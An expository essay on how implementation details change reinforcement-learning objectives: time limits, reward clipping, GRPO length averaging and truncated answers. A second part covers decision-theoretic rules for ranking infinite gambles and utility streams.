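In one example, an agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0 or jump into a trap. The jump earns 1, but every later step in the trap gives a reward of −1. Let the time limit T be 10 steps and the discount factor γ be 0.99. If the episode really ends at the limit, the agent should jump at the last step, which is worth 0.91 when discounted to the start. If the limit only interrupts the episode, the trap is worth −100 from then on, so the same jump is worth about −89.5 and the agent should never jump.

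These are two different objectives, and either could be the right one. A common implementation creates a further problem by treating the time limit as an ending without telling the agent how much time remains. The same state then seems to have different values depending on when the episode stops, and the agent learns an average of those values. Pardo and colleagues illustrate this with a grid that has two goals, worth 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, and episodes last at most three steps.

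| Training method | What the agent learns |
|---|---|
| real ending, remaining time visible | go to the closest goal if there is time, otherwise stay put |
| interruption, with bootstrapping | go to the most rewarding goal |
| real ending, remaining time hidden | go to the closest goal even if there is no time |

The third policy is a learning failure, since it isn't the best one under either objective.

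The same difference appeared in experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns rewards for moving forward. When episodes were limited to 300 steps and the robot could observe the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. With bootstrapping, a robot trained on 200-step episodes learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The robots behaved differently because they had different tasks, although the physics and the rewards at each step were the same.

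### Clipping large rewards

In 2015, a program called DQN learned to play many Atari video games with the same training settings. Scores vary enormously between games, so its designers clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1. The two objectives are the expected values of

original: ∑ γ^t × r_t

clipped: ∑ γ^t × max(−1, min(1, r_t))

In *Ms. Pac-Man*, a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost can be worth 1,600 (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*). Without discounting, an agent choosing between ten pellets and one such ghost should choose the ghost, by 1,600 points to 250. After clipping, the ten pellets are worth 10 in total and the ghost is worth 1, so the agent should choose the pellets. If every reward is at least 1, clipping makes the agent maximize the number of times it scores instead of its total score.

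Engineers introduced reward clipping to help the agent learn, but it changes the objective. Van Hasselt and colleagues developed Pop-Art to help the agent learn without changing the objective. Pop-Art keeps the original rewards but continually rescales the numbers that the network has to predict. Each time it rescales them, it also adjusts the network's last layer so that existing predictions stay the same.

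Pop-Art scored at least as well as clipping on 32 of 57 games, with 200 million frames of training per game. The median difference was only 0.4%, but the results differed greatly in some games. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the Pop-Art agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In *Time Pilot*, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly for a large reward, but the agent trained with clipped rewards, which shot at anything that moved, scored more in the long run.

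This doesn't mean that the clipped rewards described *Time Pilot* better. Both agents used γ = 0.99, so they were trained mainly to maximize reward over the next dozen or so seconds, while the researchers judged them on games of up to 30 minutes. Restoring the true rewards removed one difference between the training objective and the final score, but the discount remained. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) treats clipping and a fixed discount as two ways of replacing the objective with one that is easier to learn.

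Simply removing the clipping did not work in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018), where agents with neither clipping nor Pop-Art learned nothing on at least half of the games. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the dominant approach by then was to compress the predicted values with a function that flattens large numbers.

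Compression keeps large rewards distinct from small ones, but it can still change which option an agent chooses. For example, an agent whose rewards are compressed with a square root might have to choose between a sure 36 points and an even chance of 100 or nothing. The gamble has the higher expected score, 50. But the agent learns the average of the compressed values, which is 5 for the gamble and 6 for the sure 36, so it takes the sure points.

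### Averaging by answer or by token

Language models that reason about mathematics or code often learn from questions whose answers a program can check. In a method called GRPO, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the model writes a group of G answers to each question. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes every token in an answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If answer i has T_i tokens and its token t contributes ℓ(i, t), there are two natural averages:

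by answer: (1/G) × ∑ over i of (1/T_i) × ∑ over t of ℓ(i, t)

by token: 1/(T_1 + ... + T_G) × ∑ over i and t of ℓ(i, t)

Suppose the model writes two correct and two wrong answers, so the advantages are +1 and −1. The table gives the weight on each token in thousandths, with a minus sign if training makes the token less likely.

| Answer | Tokens | Weight per token, by answer | Weight per token, by token |
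|---|---|---|---|
| correct, short | 100 | +2.5 | +1 |
| correct, long | 400 | +0.625 | +1 |
| wrong, short | 100 | −2.5 | −1 |
| wrong, long | 400 | −0.625 | −1 |

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that averaging by answer encourages the model to write short answers when it is right and long ones when it is wrong, because this average divides by each answer's length. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although the written PPO objective doesn't include it.

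A short calculation shows that this can reverse a ranking. Leave out the standard deviation for now, and suppose the model currently answers half of the questions correctly. Averaging by answer then pushes it as if a correct answer earned 0.5 divided by its length and a wrong one lost 0.5 divided by its length. Compare two policies whose correct answers all have 100 tokens:

- The first is right 50% of the time, and its wrong answers have 100 tokens. It scores 0.
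- The second is right 48% of the time, and its wrong answers have 400 tokens. It scores 0.00175.

The update favors the second policy, although that policy is less accurate. The implied reward also changes whenever the model's accuracy changes, so this update, like the one Nota and Thomas studied, isn't in general the gradient of any single objective.

Dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards changes the objective in another way. If the model solves a question with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the gradient of p by this amount gives the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so training maximizes the sum of that function over questions instead of the sum of p.

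| Success rates on two questions | Average success rate | Sum of 2 arcsin √p |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 90% | 90% | 5.00 |
| 100% and 78% | 89% | 5.31 |

Liu and colleagues removed both divisions from GRPO and called the result Dr. GRPO. They trained the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with each method on competition mathematics and tested it on five benchmarks. Answers kept getting longer under GRPO even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Under Dr. GRPO, length leveled off, wrong answers were much shorter, and reasoning performance did not decline. Part of the increase in length therefore came from the formula, although many researchers had interpreted longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason. Since the experiment removed both divisions together, it doesn't fully separate their effects.

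*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and several universities, averages by token instead. In large groups, this multiplies every weight for a given question by about the same amount, so it changes the size of that question's update but not its direction. It can still change how much each question counts relative to the others, because a question with long answers has a larger divisor.

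### Evidence on the two averages

The choice of average affects accuracy less than it affects length. DAPO's developers started from plain GRPO and added their changes one at a time, testing Qwen2.5-32B on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. Averaging by token raised the score only from 41 to 42, though they report that it made training more stable and the growth in length healthier. *VL Norm* (2025) compared three ways of averaging on a number puzzle and mathematics, using two model sizes. GRPO had the highest average score, 0.680, followed by DAPO's average by token at 0.672 and Dr. GRPO at 0.662. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) switched to the Dr. GRPO correction to check an earlier finding about learning from correct and wrong answers, and the trends stayed the same.

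*Balanced Aggregation* compared averaging by token with averaging by answer on two models and two sets of training questions. At their best point in training, models trained with token averaging were more accurate in three of the four combinations. At the last step, models trained with answer averaging were more accurate in three of the four. The differences ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points.

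The paper proposes averaging by token separately within the correct and the wrong answers, then weighting the two results by the number of answers in each group. This method was the most accurate in three of the four combinations at the last step, but in only two at the best point. It prevents the longer group from dominating the update, a dominance the paper considers a bias in averaging by token. However, the true gradient of expected accuracy also gives longer answers more total influence, because they contain more decisions to adjust. If the objective is accuracy, the problem with averaging by token is therefore its instability rather than a difference in goal.

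How much the choice matters depends on the task and on the rest of the algorithm:

- *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) finds the length bias fairly mild in GRPO, where the contributions of correct and wrong answers roughly balance, but stronger in a related method called GSPO.
- *Learning When to Think* (2026) trains a model to choose between brief and long reasoning. It averages by token because averaging by answer would weaken learning in the long mode, which handles the hardest problems.
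- In *Falcon Perception-HD* (2026), a vision model lists the objects in an image. Short lists were more likely to earn a positive advantage early in training, so averaging by answer pushed the model to report fewer objects. The developers divided by a constant instead.

*What Broke & Why* describes two runs that used the same data, rewards and settings and differed only in the line of code that averages the loss. One model's answers gradually became more concise, and the other's became rambling.

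### Answers that hit the length limit

Every training run also has a maximum answer length, and engineers have to decide what reward an unfinished answer gets. In *DAPO*, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns −1. Its developers compare three treatments of answers that are too long:

- The default gives an answer that hits the limit a penalty.
- Filtering leaves the answer out of the loss, so that it makes no tokens more or less likely.
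- A soft penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily until it reaches −1 at the limit of 20,480.

The default penalty can punish sound reasoning merely for being long. Filtering avoids this, but a filtered answer has no effect on the loss, which is equivalent to giving it exactly the group's average reward. With a default penalty of −1, we can compare policy A, which the model currently follows, with policy B.

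| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Value with the default | Value with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.48 |

With filtering, each cut-off answer counts as 0.20, the current average, so the update favors B even though B solves fewer questions. A model about to give a wrong answer therefore does better by reaching the length limit than by finishing.

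The soft penalty changes the objective in the opposite direction. An answer of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5, so a policy that always writes answers of that length and is right 60% of the time has an expected reward of −0.3. A policy that writes short answers and is right 50% of the time has a higher expected reward of 0.

In DAPO's experiments, filtering raised the AIME score from 30 to 36, and the soft penalty later raised it from 38 to 41. *VL Norm* tested both on the number puzzle with a smaller model and found neither effective. Filtering produced the longest answers, probably because the model was no longer penalized for exceeding the limit. The soft penalty produced the shortest answers, which limited both exploration and performance.

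## Acting only on comparisons that every definition supports

An engineer who can't decide between two averages can compute both and check whether the same policy scores higher on both. Lauwers and Vallentyne propose something similar for gambles without an expected value. The agent ranks two options only if every admissible way of adding up their value gives the same ranking. The agent then doesn't need to pick a single definition of expected value, but someone still has to decide which definitions are admissible.

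### Covering sequences

Lauwers and Vallentyne begin with value spread over days. A covering sequence is a series of growing sets of days. Each set spans a limited stretch of time and contains the set before it, and every day eventually belongs to some set. The agent adds up the value in each set and checks what the totals approach. A covering sequence is admissible if it meets two conditions:

- Its sets are convex, so they have no gaps. A set that includes Monday and Wednesday also includes Tuesday.
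- Its sets are quasi-symmetric. If time has no beginning and no end, they all have the same midpoint, so they extend equally far into the past and the future.

These conditions don't always produce a verdict. Suppose every day up to today is worth −1 and every later day is worth +1. Sets centered on today always total −1, while sets centered on yesterday soon reach −3 and stay there. Lauwers and Vallentyne accept that such a life has no determinate value.

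Each outcome of a gamble is treated as a point with two coordinates, its probability and its payoff. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so every set in the sequence must be symmetric about a probability of 1/2. Payoffs have no upper or lower bound, so every set must also be symmetric about some payoff, which is the same for all the sets.

In the Pasadena game, these conditions exclude the order with two losses for every gain, which counts the loss of 4 on toss 4 before the gain of 2.67 on toss 3. Suppose a set centered on a payoff of 0 includes the loss of 4, which is the point (1/16, −4).

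1. By symmetry, the set also includes (15/16, −4), (1/16, 4) and (15/16, 4).
2. By convexity, it includes the whole rectangle between these four corners.
3. The rectangle contains (1/2, 2), (1/4, −2) and (1/8, 2.67), which are the outcomes of the first three tosses.

The agent therefore can't count the fourth outcome without the first three. Each later outcome likewise can't be counted without all the earlier ones, so the totals approach ln 2, or about 0.693. If the sets are centered on a payoff of 50 instead, they extend 100 units further above zero than below it. But large payoffs are so far apart that this eventually changes the total by at most one term, and the terms shrink to zero. Every admissible sequence gives ln 2, so the agent should choose the game over a sure 0.5.

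### A game with a range of values

Admissible sequences can give different results for a slight variant of the Pasadena game. Lauwers and Vallentyne keep the game's losses but split each gain into many gains, each less likely than the original and nearly the same size. The new payoffs are spread evenly above and below the original payoff, so their products of probability and payoff add up to the original product.

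| Original gain | Probability | Number of parts | Probability of each part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/4 |
| 2.67 | 1/8 | 8 | 1/64 |
| 6.40 | 1/32 | 32 | 1/1,024 |

If the sets grow by payoff size alone, the parts enter at about the same time as the original gain would have, and the total approaches 0.693. But an admissible sequence can also limit probability. For example, it can count only outcomes with a probability of at least 1/j and a size below j, with j growing. The gains then enter late, alongside much rarer losses, and the totals (0.5, 0.25, 0.417 and so on) approach 0.347. The game is therefore worth somewhere between 0.347 and 0.693, so the agent can't rank it against a sure 0.5.

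This result is hard to accept. Suppose each part differs from the original gain by less than 0.001, and compare the split game with a Pasadena game in which every payoff is 0.001 lower. If the same coin tosses determine the payoffs of both games, the split game pays more in every state. The reduced Pasadena game is worth 0.692 on every admissible sequence, but the split game is worth only 0.347 on one of them, so the rule ranks neither game above the other.

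Lauwers and Vallentyne admit that it is strange for such splitting to affect a game's value. They reply that infinitely many changes can do harm together even if each is harmless on its own. For example, repeatedly moving the accumulated value in the stream 1, 1, 1, ... one step later gives 0, 2, 1, 1, ..., then 0, 0, 3, 1, ..., and in the limit a stream of zeros. This explains how splitting could change a game's value, but not why an agent should fail to prefer a game that pays more in every state. Lauwers and Vallentyne themselves accept that an agent should prefer such a game.

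### Who decides what is admissible

In later work, Vallentyne and Lauwers replace covering sequences with long-run averages. They give each gamble an interval whose lower end is the highest number that the average of many plays almost certainly exceeds, and whose upper end is the lowest number that the average almost certainly stays below. If one gamble's interval is [4, 5] and another's is [2, 3], the first gamble is between 1 and 3 units better than the second.

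The table compares the two rules with two other possible standards. The Arroyo game has the same products as the Pasadena game, but its large payoffs are more common.

| What counts as admissible | Pasadena | Split Pasadena | Arroyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| convex sets with a fixed center | 0.693 | 0.347 to 0.693 | 0.693 |
| long-run averages | 0.693 | 0.693 | −∞ to ∞ |
| windows from −M to cM, for any fixed c | 0.693 | 0.693 | −∞ to ∞ |
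| every order of addition | −∞ to ∞ | −∞ to ∞ | −∞ to ∞ |

An agent that follows the covering-sequence rule prefers the Arroyo game to a sure 0.5 but can't rank the split game. An agent that uses long-run averages instead prefers the split game but can't rank the Arroyo game, so neither rule is simply more cautious than the other. The same two philosophers defended both rules.

Lauwers and Vallentyne say the weakest part of their approach is its use of probability and payoff as coordinates. They compare it with a moral theory that gives people weights that add up to 1, and values an outcome by multiplying each person's benefit by their weight and adding the results. The arithmetic is the same as for a gamble, but they see no reason to require the sets of people to be convex or symmetric. They concede they have no compelling argument for treating probabilities differently.

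Ord looks for comparisons on which all ultrafilters agree. For streams of utility, these are exactly the comparisons that overtaking makes. Jonsson's streams 2, 0, 2, 0, ... and 1.2, 2, 0, 2, ... are left unranked because the first is better under some ultrafilters and the second is better under others.

But ultrafilters can agree only because Ord has fixed the order of addition. Adding up the St Petersburg game payoff by payoff instead of toss by toss can reverse its ranking under every ultrafilter. How much an agent can learn from unanimous agreement therefore depends on the range of definitions it consults.

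### Stochastic dominance as common ground

A very cautious agent could rely on stochastic dominance alone, which compares the chances of exceeding each payoff level. This ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game but doesn't settle the umbrella problem. Leaving the umbrella at home offers a higher chance of a utility above 7 but a lower chance of a utility above 3, so neither option dominates. An agent that used no other principle would have no guidance in most ordinary decisions.

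Some theories don't support even this minimal verdict. In Seidenfeld and colleagues' example, the coherent prices of X − Z and Y − Z add up to 2 units, so at least one of them is 1 or more. The agent must then prefer at least one of X and Y to Z plus half a unit, although Z plus half a unit stochastically dominates both.

Vallentyne and Lauwers's rule also departs from stochastic dominance. They describe two gambles that depend on the same coin flip. On heads, the first pays a St Petersburg prize and the second pays nothing, and on tails the payoffs are reversed. The gambles have the same distribution, but the difference between them has no stable long-run average, so they call the gambles incomparable. Adding 1 unit to every payoff of the first gamble makes it stochastically dominate the second, but the two remain incomparable under the rule. A designer who wants the agreed comparisons to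 include those implied by stochastic dominance has to exclude such theories from the start.

### Complete rankings that nobody can describe

The obvious remedy is to extend the ranking to cover unranked pairs. For infinite streams, this is hard to do while respecting both Strong Pareto and Finite Anonymity, applied here to steps instead of people.

Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete rankings satisfying both principles exist. He started from the comparisons that the two principles require and used a theorem that any such partial ranking has a complete extension. That theorem depends on the axiom of choice, so it doesn't provide a way to construct the extension. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, shows that no explicit description can define such a ranking, and that its existence can't be proved from the axioms behind almost all of formal economics,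 which include only a weak form of the axiom of choice. If two streams are drawn at random, the probability that the first is at least as good as the second under such a ranking isn't well defined.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers, 2009) gives a different proof that needs only rewards of 0 and 1. Any infinite list of steps can serve as markers that define two streams. Stream P gives a reward of 1 from the first marker until the second, from the third until the fourth, and so on. Stream Q gives a reward of 1 from the second marker until the third, from the fourth until the fifth, and so on. With markers at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, P is Hutter's stream of doubling blocks, and Q is the same stream with the 0s and 1s exchanged.

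1. For every list of markers, a complete ranking must determine whether Q is better than P.
2. Deleting the first marker exchanges the two streams, except for one finite block.
3. Lauwers shows that deleting more markers can compensate for that block and break any tie. Every list therefore contains another infinite list for which the answer is the opposite.
4. The lists for which Q is better form what mathematicians call a non-Ramsey set. Without the axiom of choice, the standard axioms of set theory don't imply that such a set exists.

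Weakening Pareto doesn't generally help. Ram Sewak Dubey showed in 2011 that the problem can arise even if a stream counts as an improvement only when it is better at every step, and *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (2026) proves a similar result for an intermediate condition. *Social welfare relations and irregular sets* (2020) shows that the rankings need strictly more of the axiom of choice than a non-Ramsey set does.

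Some of these complete rankings, however, strictly rank almost every pair of streams. Greinecker and Nielsen prove this in a correction to *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, refuting Zame's claim that such rankings must leave almost all pairs tied. Zame's other theorems still hold, so nobody can write down any of these complete rankings.

A designer can get an explicit complete ranking by caring less about small groups of steps. In *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto*, Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) require only that a stream rank higher when it is better at nearly all steps (a share that approaches 100%) and worse at none. An explicit complete ranking can meet this requirement and Finite Anonymity if and only if utility has finitely many possible levels. Ranking streams by the lower limit of their long-run average works in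 that case, because every improvement has some minimum size, but it ignores any loss confined to finitely many steps.

The impossibility results also concern all streams at once, whereas a software agent compares only streams it can describe. Those streams form a countable list, so a designer could in principle complete their ranking one pair at a time without the axiom of choice. The designer would still have to decide each unranked pair arbitrarily, and each decision could settle other pairs, so the final ranking would depend on where in the list the designer started.

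### Choosing between unranked options

Many philosophers think a rational agent may leave options unranked. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that the agent's preferences can be completed without violating the other requirements of rationality. But an agent still has to act when it can't rank its options.

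The simplest policy is to choose arbitrarily between unranked options. Suppose an agent that uses covering sequences has a sure 0.6. It may exchange this for the split Pasadena game, since the two are unranked, and then exchange the game for a sure 0.5. Each trade is permissible, but the agent ends up with 0.1 units less. Repeating such trades can't lose it more than about 0.35 units in total, because the game is definitely better than any sure amount below 0.347 and worse than any above 0.693. If the interval of unranked amounts runs from −∞ to ∞, the possible loss has no limit. An agent that relies on long-run averages could exchange a sure gain of 1,000 for the Arroyo game, then the game for a sure loss of 1,000.

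The agent could instead keep what it has unless the alternative is definitely better. This prevents both losses. It also helps Lin, the character who paid $50 for a ride to exchange one St Petersburg ticket for another plus $100, then went home without trading. Russell and Isaacs assume that Lin can compare any two options. Under Vallentyne and Lauwers's rule, her ticket and the alternative are unranked, so she stays at home and keeps her $50. But she would also refuse to trade if the stranger offering the exchange were standing next to her, even though the other ticket plus $100 stochastically dominates her own. Keeping the default also makes an agent's choice depend on what it starts with. If two agents have the same utilities and beliefs, but one starts with a sure 0.6 and the other with the split game, each keeps what it has.

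A tie-breaker avoids this dependence but can create a cycle. Suppose an agent uses energy consumption to choose between unranked options.

| Option | Value | Energy used |
|---|---|---|
| sure 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 |
| split Pasadena game | 0.347 to 0.693 | 2 |
| sure 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The agent prefers the sure 0.6 to the sure 0.5 because 0.6 is worth more. It prefers the game to the sure 0.6, and the sure 0.5 to the game, because in both cases the preferred option uses less energy. These preferences form a cycle, so whichever option the agent has, it prefers one of the others.

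Assigning one number to each interval avoids the cycle, but it requires the designer to choose a single definition of value. An agent that uses the lower end values the split game at 0.347 and takes the sure 0.5, while an agent that uses the midpoint values it at 0.520 and plays.

A single ultrafilter would break ties between streams consistently and preserve every ranking given by the overtaking criterion, but no designer can specify one. Designers can easily specify a discount factor γ instead, but its value determines which of Jonsson's two streams ranks higher. If most of an agent's options are unranked and it uses discounting to break ties, γ determines most of what it does.
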